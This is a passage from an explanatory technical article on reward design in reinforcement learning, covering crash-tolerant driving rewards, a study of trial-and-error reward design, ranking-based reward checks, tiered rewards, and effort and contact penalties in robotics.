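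Even so, the agent collided with other vehicles far less often than Roach, an earlier reinforcement learning agent whose reward is a sum of several terms. Its collision rate was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the reward for the rest of the route. That reward is 50 points at the halfway mark but only 5 when 5% of the route remains, so the agent has much less incentive to avoid a crash near the destination.

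The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the new agent also trained on 30 times as much data. But the new reward helped make training on that much data possible. Doing so in a reasonable time requires larger batches for each update to the policy. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the batch size, the driving score (out of 100) of an agent trained with Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2, and on many routes the car did not drive at all. With the new reward, the score rose from 21 to 38.

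Roach's reward could also teach a car to stand still at green lights. It includes a bonus for matching a desired speed. At a red light that speed is zero, so a waiting car collects the bonus at every step. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some policies learned to sit through the green phase and wait for the next red.

### A lenient reward and a fairly careful driver

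Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated drivers to serve as background traffic in tests of self-driving systems. Each training scene reproduces nine seconds of real traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. One policy controls up to 64 vehicles, and each has to reach the recorded vehicle's final position. The reward is 1.0 for reaching this goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. A collision does not end the episode, so the penalties for repeated collisions add up.

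Without discounting, a vehicle that collides once and then arrives has a return of 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25, while a vehicle that stays put has a return of 0. The reward therefore favours driving even if every trip includes a collision.

The trained policy drove much better than that. In 10,000 scenes it had not seen before, 99.81% of vehicles reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Excluding vehicles that started almost at their goals, the figures were 99.40%, 0.5% and 0.6%. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that this amounts to roughly one crash every 30 minutes, which they acknowledge is well below human ability. At an average of 50 km/h, that would be one crash every 25 km, about a thousand times the San Francisco rate.

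The check compares a collision with staying parked, but a skilled driver can usually arrive without colliding. Doing so returns 1.0, and an avoidable collision always returns 0.75 less, so training reduces such collisions even though the reward fails the check. The accepted crash rate is therefore a poor prediction of how often a trained policy will crash.

The reward function is more informative about cases where safety and the goal conflict. If a vehicle can reach its goal in time only by forcing its way past another, it earns 0.25 for doing so even if a collision is certain, and 0 for giving up. Cornelisse and colleagues report that vehicles with distant goals tried to squeeze past others before time ran out, and that these scenes had more collisions. This behaviour is consistent with the reward, but they did not train with other weights to see whether it changed.

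The reward also gives little incentive to eliminate the last few crashes. At a collision rate of 0.5%, the average penalty per trip is 0.005 × 0.75, or about 0.004. A more cautious policy that avoided every collision but failed to reach the goal in an extra 1% of trips would have a lower return, so training would favour the less cautious one.

Discounting complicates the check because it affects what the agent maximises. Knox and colleagues leave it out because they regard it as a technique for learning, not part of the task. Cornelisse and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 with ten steps per second. A vehicle that collides after three seconds and arrives after six then receives a discounted reward of 0.547 for arriving and a discounted penalty of 0.555 for colliding. Its return is −0.008, slightly worse than staying put. On shorter trips, colliding and then arriving still gives a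 higher return than staying put.

Cornelisse and colleagues warn that even these penalties can make agents freeze, because an agent driving at random hits a road edge far more often than it reaches a goal. Their remedy is to make the agents explore enough to find some goals early in training. Another option is to remove a vehicle when it collides instead of penalising it, so that it only loses its chance of reaching the goal.

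### Driving rewards since the review

Abouelazm and colleagues found much the same practice three years after the first review. They list 13 papers that add the reward terms together and nine that tune a weight for each term by hand. Even in a simple sum, the size of each term acts as a weight. A typical collision penalty is a single hand-set number, the same for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The only method they found for validating a driving reward was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, some of which they consider impractical to do by hand. Searching for every loophole by hand is certainly impractical, but comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for staying parked takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

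The same arithmetic works on two newer reward functions compared in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). Both give 2.0 for reaching the goal, but one subtracts 0.5 for a collision and the other subtracts 3.0. If a crash also means missing the goal, and the smaller terms are ignored, the first reward accepts a crash on up to 80% of trips and the second on up to 40%.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives each simulated driver its own collision weight, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by a factor that grows with speed. At 10 metres per second, a driver with a weight of 0.5 loses 1.0 in a collision, as much as it earns by reaching four waypoints along its route. A driver with a weight near zero receives almost no penalty, but the collision ends the drive, so it loses any further rewards. The leniency is partly deliberate, since the random weights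 are meant to fill the roads with varied drivers.

Some reward functions have the opposite flaw. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car would receive this bonus until the episode ends.

Abouelazm and colleagues suggest replacing weights with a ranking of rules, so that a less important rule can never outweigh a more important one. But every drive carries some risk of a collision, so a car that put safety strictly first would never set off. One ranked method they discuss avoids this by giving each objective a threshold, which someone has to choose by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a broader move from fixed weights to weights that algorithms tune or learn from expert driving.

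### Ranking more than two drives

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) turned the ordering test into a score in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A person ranks a set of drives, the reward function ranks the same drives by their returns, and the score measures how well the rankings agree. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based shaping does not affect the score as long as the drives being compared start from the same situations.

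In their example, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10%, for an average return of 4. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

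Without the gamble, the same reward function would score a perfect 1, because it ranks the three certain outcomes correctly. The score can therefore show an unacceptable tolerance for risk only if the designer includes risky options in the set. It also weights every pair equally, however dangerous it would be to rank that pair wrongly.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of reward functions for the simulated animal that has to eat and drink. Without the score, they picked the reward function that trained better policies in 65% of cases, compared with 93% with it. The ranking came from the task metric instead of a human expert, so the study does not show how well the score works when human judgements are inconsistent.

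*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses such judgements to set the weights in the first place. Each judgement rules out some combinations of weights, and further questions narrow the range. In the example with 10 km trips and 1 point per kilometre, the penalty must be above 5 if people prefer a parked car to a crash halfway, and above 995 if they prefer a parked car to one that crashes on one trip in 100. To reach the San Francisco standard, the designer would have to ask about a car that crashes on one trip in about 2,500, which people may find hard to distinguish from one in 250.

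## What expert designers do wrong: a controlled study of trial and error

All the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used rewards designed by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) then studied how trial and error affects reward functions in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They surveyed practitioners, trained agents on thousands of reward functions, and watched 30 people design one.

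The survey had 24 respondents, from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two universities. All had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 (92%) had used trial and error on the latest one. Most judged their rewards by watching the trained agent. Only two had scored example behaviour with the reward, which doesn't require training an agent. When performance levelled off too low, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the learning algorithm or its settings, so respondents sometimes used the reward to make up for a weak learning algorithm.

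### A reward made of four numbers

The experiments use a version of Singh and colleagues' simulation of a hungry and thirsty animal, with food and water in different corners of a small grid. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and walls block some moves. The animal is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. Thirst returns with 10% probability on each step. The task metric is again the number of steps without hunger.

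The reward depends only on whether the animal is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so it consists of four numbers. Booth and colleagues write them in a fixed order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the task metric. Algorithms can often learn from it, but many learn faster if the reward also penalises hunger or adds a bonus for quenching thirst.

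### Rewards that suit only one learner

In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training data closely but does badly on new data. Booth and colleagues apply the idea to rewards. They call a reward overfit to one training setup (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) if some other reward produces policies that score worse on the task metric in that setup but better across a wider range of setups.

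To see how common this is, they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, with each of the four numbers between −1 and 1. They used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the future reward for every action in every situation. For each reward function, they ran ten training runs of 2,000 episodes at each of three discount factors and two learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates. The score was the total number of steps without hunger during training, so it measured speed of learning as well as the final result.

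They then ranked the rewards in each setup and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Setups compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
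| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Pairs drawn from four algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that only about 53.5% of reward pairs have the same order in both setups. Knowing which of two rewards works better at a discount factor of 0.99 barely helps predict which works better at 0.8.

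The discount results need careful interpretation because changing the discount factor can change the best policy as well as the learning. With the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], the animal averaged about 50 steps without hunger per episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and only 5 at 0.5. This reward penalises hunger by an extra 0.05 per step once the animal has drunk. Suppose the food is five steps from the water. At a discount factor of 0.5, the extra penalty during the walk totals about 0.10, while even an endless meal afterwards adds only about 0.03. An animal that never drinks has then learned the best policy for this reward.

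The learning rate has no such effect on the best policy, so the correlation of 0.11 in that row is cleaner evidence of overfitting. Some of the disagreement must still be noise, since two rewards of similar quality can swap ranks over ten runs, so Booth and colleagues retested the most extreme cases. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained with the reward [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] averaged about 39 steps without hunger per episode at the lower learning rate and 14 at the higher one.

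Deep learning algorithms take minutes per run, so the comparison between algorithms used a smaller set of rewards that participants had written in the user study. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the algorithm DDQN kept the animal free of hunger for about 46 steps per episode, and A2C for almost none. In 30 further runs, DDQN averaged about 28 steps and A2C about 3. The gap remained large, though it shrank, as usually happens when researchers select the most extreme case and repeat it.

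Some rewards carried over much better. The reward that performed best at a discount factor of 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did at least as well in the retests as the rewards that had performed best at 0.8 and 0.5. The plain task metric was the best reward for both A2C and a third deep learning algorithm, PPO. An engineer who tries a reward in several setups therefore has some chance of finding one that carries over.

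Overfitting also distorts research. If a team tunes its reward around a new algorithm and then tests an older algorithm on the same reward, the older one may perform worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. The problem can spread when people reuse rewards, and 15 of the 24 survey respondents had drawn on someone else's reward for their first version.

### Thirty designers, one hour each

For their user study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. All had worked on or with reinforcement learning methods in research, or had passed a class that covered them in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. During that hour, they trained at least three agents and thought aloud as they worked. The designers of the ten best agents would get a $10 bonus. The first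 12 participants struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4-by-4 grid.

They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], yet 97% of the participants added shaping.

To check each submitted reward, the researchers computed its best policy directly and compared it with the best policy for the task metric. A failure means the reward describes the wrong task, since a weak learning algorithm can't cause it. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners, so 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that described the wrong task.

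The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, and a third of the possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners. A participant who trained only three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. Some participants may therefore never have been able to see their reward fail, although they knew that the corners were random.

The researchers tested for overfitting by training agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard deep learning algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if a rejected reward beat the submitted one by at least 4 steps without hunger per episode with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants tested, 15 (68%) had overfit. The test excluded people who had tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even in the easy layout. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave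 about 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2.

That test makes overfitting easy to find, because one better result with one algorithm is enough. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 people (46%) had rejected a clearly better reward. The participants also had little reason to care about other algorithms, because their bonus depended only on how well the reward worked with the one they had chosen. The 53% is more worrying, because a better learner gets worse results when the reward's best policy is wrong.

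### Grading states instead of adding them up

Recordings of participants thinking aloud help explain these failures. One participant, P25, gave the maximum reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. P25 thought being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. About 83% of participants graded the states in this way.

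Each number looks sensible by itself, but the best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. To see why, take food and water nine steps apart, the longest distance on the small grid, and follow the animal on a lucky trip during which thirst returns only at the tenth bite:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry only | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
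| Eat, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Eat as thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

Drinking for 29 steps earns a reward of 8.7. Over a full episode of 200 steps, repeated trips earn about 18 and constant drinking earns 60. Repeated trips are nevertheless better by the task metric, with about 69 steps free of hunger compared with none for constant drinking. Most real trips would go worse than this one, because the animal reaches the food without becoming thirsty only 39% of the time.

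The best policy depends on the differences between the four rewards and on how long the animal spends in each state, not on whether the 0.3 is positive. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.3 from all four numbers would lower every return by 60 and leave the best policy unchanged. A step of eating earns 0.7 more than a step of drinking, and a step of walking back thirsty earns 1.3 less. This trip has about as many steps of eating as of walking back thirsty, so the trip earns less than drinking. Lowering only the 0.3 to zero would not fix this, because the trip would then total −0.35 and drinking would total 0. Another participant remarked that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large because the animal would incur it on the way back to the water.

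The same sums explain why a reward can work in one layout and fail in another. Participant P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. With three steps between food and water, the lucky trip averages 0.67 per step, more than the 0.5 for drinking. With nine steps it averages 0.48, so the animal does better to stay at the water. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed the best policies. P23 had said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the animal at the water. Only about 30% of participants ever mentioned that rewards add up over time.

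It is hard to say how often working engineers make this mistake, because the study covers one small task in one-hour sessions and most of the participants were students. An engineer with a week to work on the task would probably notice that the animal never eats. But in other ways the exercise was easier than a real project, because the reward had only four numbers and everyone knew the exact task metric. The published driving rewards that scored a crash above a parked car certainly took more than an hour to design, yet adding up their terms over a whole trip was enough to reveal the error.

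### Tuning the reward with the learner

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The engineer can then tune the second version freely and judge the results by the first.

Dierkes and colleagues automated this division of labour with the optimiser that tuned the table-wiping robot arm, which judges each trained policy by a separate task score. These are the median scores for two simulated walking robots, where a higher score means that the robot walked further:

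| Robot and algorithm | Defaults | Only weights tuned | Only settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, Soft Actor-Critic | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Four-legged "Ant", PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |

On the easier Ant task, tuning the settings alone did just as well as tuning both. The larger search added little computation, because in most Soft Actor-Critic experiments it caught up with the better of the two separate searches after about a third of the budget.

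The optimiser can also favour consistency. When Dierkes and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the task score from its average, the variation in the humanoid's results with Soft Actor-Critic fell from 12% to 1%, without lowering the average.

This method deliberately fits the reward to one algorithm, so it does not prevent overfitting. That is fine for a company that only needs the trained policy, but the reward weights may be a poor starting point in a different setup. The search also needs a task score that a program can calculate.

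### Scoring whole episodes

When nobody can write such a score, the designer can fall back on human rankings, as in the driving example from Muslimani and colleagues. They call their measure the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, and it is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y$ the number tied only in the person's.

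Computing the coefficient would have revealed P25's mistake before any training. A person who knows the task ranks an episode of repeated trips above one of constant drinking, but their returns are 18 and 60 respectively, so the coefficient for this pair alone is −1. The designer can still choose reward values by feel, because the calculation adds them up over the whole episode.

Their test with the simulated animal used rewards that Booth's participants had written. People rated their mental workload at about 2.0 on a 7-point scale with the coefficient and 3.2 without it. Ranking 12 varied episodes gave nearly the same scores as ranking 1,200, but the people in the test were given the ranking and didn't have to produce it themselves.

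In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task than choosing between two finished rewards. They had to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, which clip an expert preferred in each pair, and the returns under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after each change. Agents trained on the final weights from these six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

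The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on very few people. In the group of five without the coefficient, the average score was 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. Since scores range from 0 to 1, one person's weights must have worked nearly every time and the other four people's hardly ever. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its average would have doubled. The coefficient also saved little work, since people who had it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

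The researchers therefore tried learning the weights directly from the expert's choices. For each pair of episodes, their method computes

$$\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_{\text{preferred}} - G_{\text{other}})\big)$$

where $G$ is an episode's return and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the result responds to the difference. This value moves smoothly from −1 to 1 as the reward comes to favour the preferred episode, so a standard optimiser can adjust the weights to increase it. With 148 comparisons, the learned weights led to a 70% landing rate, about as good as the people who had the coefficient. The game's default reward, however, reached 100%.

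The same team used the method to give cars in Gran Turismo 7 different driving styles. The method learned a collision weight of 2.4, up from the default of 0.5, and an overtaking weight of zero from 118 comparisons that favoured timid driving. The resulting agents had fewer collisions and finished further back. With preferences for aggressive driving, the collision weight fell almost to zero and the overtaking weight rose to 2.7, but the agents did not finish significantly higher, perhaps because they lost time through contact and trips off the track.

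*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* also sets weights from comparisons, but it uses imaginary episodes. An algorithm describes two episodes by their totals, such as trip time and cost, and the person chooses the one they would prefer. Because the person compares totals from the start, they have no opportunity to grade single states.

### Deriving the numbers from an ordering of states

People seem to find it natural to sort states into good and bad ones, and Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, worked out how to turn such an ordering into numbers. In the simplest case there are three tiers: obstacles, ordinary states and goals. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the episode. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the rewards must satisfy

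$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{ordinary}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

The middle term is the total discounted reward for wandering among ordinary states forever. The rule therefore makes reaching the goal better than wandering forever, and hitting an obstacle worse.

A designer can put the three rewards in the right order and still get bad behaviour. In a small grid with lava, Zhou and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.9 and the rewards to −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary state and 0 for the goal. Endless wandering then totals −0.9/0.1 = −9, so an agent that cannot reach the goal quickly gets more reward by walking into the lava. The same effect makes an agent crash to escape a per-step penalty. Lowering the lava reward to −10 satisfies the rule. Zhou and colleagues also sampled 1,000 correctly ordered rewards for this grid at random. For 90.5% of them, the policy that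 maximised reward could be improved on: another policy reached the goal sooner or more often without hitting lava any sooner or more often, or hit lava later or less often without reaching the goal any later or less often. They proved that rewards that follow the rule avoid this fault in every environment.

With more than three tiers, the designer can also mark progress, for example by giving the states after each subgoal their own tier. On three navigation tasks with image input, agents with tiered rewards learned faster than agents that lost 1 point per step until they reached the goal. But at a discount factor of 0.9, each tier's penalty has to be more than ten times that of the tier above. With nine tiers, the largest penalty is over ten million times the smallest, and once the designer rescales them for a neural network, the top tiers' penalties are all close to zero. In one of the three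 tasks, more than five tiers slowed learning, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to this rescaling.

The guarantee does not cover the hungry and thirsty animal, because eating doesn't end its episode and it has to keep going back for water. Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't determine the exact size of the penalty. In the lava example, −10 and −1,000 both satisfy the rule, but with −1,000 the agent will accept much longer detours to reduce a small risk of falling in. The designer still has to decide how much delay a lower risk is worth.

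## Robots and factories: penalties on effort, contact, cost and delay

Many penalties in robotics fall on things that the task requires. A robot can't lift a cup without torque or press a button without contact, whereas a game character can reach its goal without touching lava. The robot can avoid such penalties completely only by not working, which makes it especially easy for training to produce a policy of doing nothing.

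### Why engineers penalise movement

One reason for these penalties is to limit wear. Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, note that a simulated motor can jump between full forward and full reverse without harm, while a real one may overheat or fail early. Another reason is to prevent collisions, which can damage the robot or the things it hits. Smooth movement may also help a policy trained in simulation work on a real machine. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, tuned simulated robot hands to move more naturally, and report that the smoother movements helped when they ran the policies on a physical hand.

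The usual penalties differ in what they leave free:

| Penalty | What it measures | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | Squared torque at each joint | Exert no force |
| Energy | Torque times joint speed | Stop moving |
| Smoothness | Change in the command between steps | Repeat the same command |
| Contact | Force on anything except the target | Stay away from objects |

A robot hand that grips a jar without moving incurs a torque penalty but no energy penalty. A motor that runs at a constant high voltage incurs no smoothness penalty.

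Schäfer and colleagues tested a smoothness penalty on a small laboratory device, a beam that two motors tilt to a target angle. The agent set a voltage between −24 and 24 volts ten times a second. The reward was minus the error in the angle, and the penalty subtracted from it was 0.25 times the standard deviation of the voltage over the last second, with the voltage rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In simulation, the penalty cut the average voltage from 21.5 to 4.3 volts, while the average error rose only from 3.05 to 3.08 degrees.

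The penalty did no harm partly because it was small. The standard deviation can't go much above 1, so the penalty stays at about 0.25 per step or less. If the reward measures the error in radians, that is equivalent to an error of 14 degrees. The targets during training were random angles between −40 and 40 degrees, so a beam that stayed level would be wrong by 20 degrees on average. Even an agent that incurred the full penalty would earn more reward by following the target than by doing nothing.

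They also trained an agent from scratch on the physical device. It came within the required 4 degrees after 200,000 steps, or about five and a half hours of operation, with an average error of 3.58 degrees and an average voltage of 3.85. They did only one run, and did not train an agent on the device without the penalty for comparison.

A low voltage alone doesn't show that a penalty has worked. In simulation, Schäfer and colleagues' original training setup, which had no smoothness penalty, averaged only 2.8 volts, but the error was 6.9 degrees. They suggest the agent may have been doing almost nothing.

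### When a penalty stops the task

In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of effort penalties in more detail. They trained over 500 policies, most of them for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward combined a bonus of 8 for pressing the right button, a penalty with a weight of 1 for distance from that button, and an effort penalty whose weight they varied from 0.05 to 20.

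The researchers tried four ways of measuring effort. Success tended to fall once the weight on effort reached about 2, depending on the measure. Above 10, agents trained with three of the four measures could not do the task, or could press only the nearest button. The fourth, which penalised only the squared muscle commands, was the least sensitive to its weight.

Under a heavy penalty, the arm failed in different ways depending on what was penalised. When the penalty included joint acceleration, the arm rose but did not bend. When it included changes in torque, the arm did not move at all. When it covered only muscle commands, the arm bent but had trouble reaching the buttons.

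The distance term mattered as much as the effort weight. Using one of the effort measures, Selder and colleagues also trained agents without the distance term, on only the bonus and the effort penalty. In the button and pointing tasks, those agents never moved. An untrained arm rarely presses the right button by chance, so at first the agent receives almost nothing but the penalty.

A fairly wide range of weights worked, so these results are less discouraging than the Arena's empty grid. Selder and colleagues recommend starting without an effort penalty and adding one only if the movement is unstable, for example if the arm trembles. This saves time, since a single training run can take 12 to 72 hours. However, the advice is based on simulations that don't model wear.

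Ding and colleagues provide an earlier example of penalties that reduced success. They added torque and energy penalties to four tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands. The weights were 0.01 for torque and 0.02 for energy, multiplied by the scale of each task's reward. They also tested an alternative, a learned reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of videos. These are the success rates:

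| Task | Original reward | With torque and energy penalties | With learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing and catching | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Handing over an object | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Opening a bottle cap | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Handling a pen | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The hands' success rate fell from 0.71 to 0.45, a relative drop of about 37%. Ding and colleagues report it as 26%, which is the drop in percentage points. The bottle cap task accounts for more than half of the drop. With the penalties, the fingers that should have twisted the cap stayed almost straight. The torque penalty may explain this, because twisting a cap requires steady force, while a throw needs only a short burst.

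The comparison used one pair of weights and five training runs per task, so it doesn't show that every torque penalty would have this effect. The original reward already included a small penalty on large actions. The added penalties also didn't produce the natural movement they were meant to encourage, and some fingers still twisted or stretched in odd ways. The learned model produced more natural movement, but across a wider set of 17 tasks it too lowered the average success rate, from 0.55 to 0.47.

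Contact penalties can have a similar effect. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button in a box. At each step the reward was 2.5 times the distance the button had moved down, minus a penalty of up to 0.2 for hitting the box, plus at most 0.001 for being near the button. If the button moved 2 cm (an invented figure) and the simulator used metres and newtons, holding the button down would earn 0.05 per step, and hitting the box with a force of 20 newtons would subtract 0.15. It would take three steps of holding the button down to make up for one such hit, or 30 if the penalty were ten times as large.

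Braun and colleagues wanted a set of policies that pressed the button in different ways, for instance with different parts of the arm. They compared their method with Domino, an existing algorithm for this purpose. When they greatly increased the collision penalty, Domino's policies stopped touching the button and their returns fell to nearly zero, which is another example of the do-nothing policy.

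The collision penalty could cause this behaviour even at its normal size. Another comparison method explored by adding random noise to the policy's parameters, which made the arm hit the box often, and its final policies also tended to avoid the button. As with Gran Turismo Sophy's collision penalty, the effect of the weight depended on how often the learner incurred the penalty.

### Learning the task first

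Policies trained with Braun and colleagues' own method still pressed the button under the larger penalty, although their returns fell. The method first searches over complete arm movements, each described by a smooth curve, and keeps the best quarter. It then trains the policies on equal parts of these stored movements and new experience, so they have examples of success from the beginning even though the penalty applies throughout.

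Another approach is to leave the penalty out at first. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, developed a two-stage version of this at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They divide the reward into task terms, which help the agent learn what to do, and behaviour terms, which describe how it should move. The two parts form a weighted sum:

$$r_w = (1-w)\, r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{behaviour}}$$

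Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent trains with $w = 0$, so it receives only the task reward.
2. The algorithm tracks the average task reward and fits a line to its recent values. When the line is nearly flat, and the reward is at least 1.5 times what random actions earned, the second stage begins.
3. Over the next 200,000 steps, $w$ rises in a straight line from zero to its target value, and then stays there.
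4. The agent continues to learn from its earlier experience. The algorithm stores the task and behaviour rewards separately for every step, so it can recalculate the total for old steps whenever $w$ changes.

The last step works only with algorithms that can learn from old data. Freitag and colleagues used two, Soft Actor-Critic and TD3, and compared each with the same algorithm trained on the full reward from the start. They ran experiments on 12 standard control tasks with a penalty on large actions, a mobile robot that had to reach a goal past obstacles, and four robot arm tasks with penalties on effort, jerky motion and abrupt commands. All the experiments were simulations, with three random seeds for each setting.

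| Tasks | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 control tasks, $w = 0.5$ | Task reward (maximum 1) | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Mobile robot, average over three weights | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Four arm tasks, $w = 0.25$ | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |

The largest gains came where the penalty had stopped the agent from learning. In one control task, where a simulated finger has to spin an object, both baselines failed to learn the task and scored about 0.45 on the full reward, largely by keeping their actions small. Two-stage training raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.83.

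The weight still mattered when training was staged. On the arm tasks, success fell as the target weight rose above 0.25, and at 0.75 it was near zero with or without the first stage. The first stage helps the agent find a good policy but doesn't change which policy maximises the full reward. If that policy is to do nothing, an agent can learn the task perfectly in the first stage and then unlearn it in the second.

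Some results were worse with two stages. In an easy version of a task where the finger turns an object, the full reward fell from 0.56 to 0.49 with TD3 and from 0.71 to 0.65 with Soft Actor-Critic. Freitag and colleagues say that most such falls occurred where the task reward was low and the baseline had exploited the behaviour terms without learning the task.

How an engineer divides the terms also matters, as in the mobile robot task. The robot received 10 for reaching the goal, but when Freitag and colleagues treated this as an ordinary task term, raising $w$ to 0.5 halved it to 5. A robot cruising at the right speed without accelerating could earn about 0.5 per step from the speed and smoothness terms, so ten steps of cruising were worth as much as reaching the goal. With Soft Actor-Critic, the second stage interfered with the task, so they kept the goal reward at 10 throughout training.

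Penalising the mobile robot for collisions mainly hindered exploration and did not produce better policies. A collision already ended the episode, so the robot could earn no further reward.

### Habits from the first stage

A staged penalty works best when the agent can gradually reduce the unwanted behaviour while still doing the task, and is less suitable when good behaviour requires a different technique. Suppose a robot can move a box by hitting it hard, which uses 0.8 units of effort, or by pushing it slowly, which uses 0.2. Both succeed, but anything in between uses 0.5 and fails. If success is worth 1 and the effort weight is 0.5, hitting returns 0.6, pushing returns 0.9 and anything in between returns −0.25.

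An agent that learned to hit the box in the first stage would have to pass through the middle course to discover pushing. If it changes its policy only a little at a time, it will probably keep hitting. Once the weight passes 1.25, the return from hitting is negative, and the agent does better by not moving. A multiplier that rises from zero can cause the same problem, as in the hazard example.

Freitag and colleagues did not test this directly, but one of their experiments gives indirect evidence. In two tasks, they erased the agent's neural networks at the start of the second stage. If habits from the first stage had trapped the agent, erasing the networks should have helped. Instead, training became unstable for a while and then reached about the same final performance. However, they had chosen these tasks because staging helped a lot in them, which made harmful habits unlikely. Each result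 also comes from only two random seeds.

On the mobile robot, however, the TD3 agents trained in two stages took larger actions than the baseline and earned slightly less reward on average, although they reached the goal at least as often. They may have kept some of the vigorous movement they learned in the first stage.

The timing of the switch seems to matter less. On a subset of the tasks, switching after 250,000 steps gave worse results than switching later, but the later switches all gave similar results. Increasing the weight slowly worked slightly better than increasing it suddenly.

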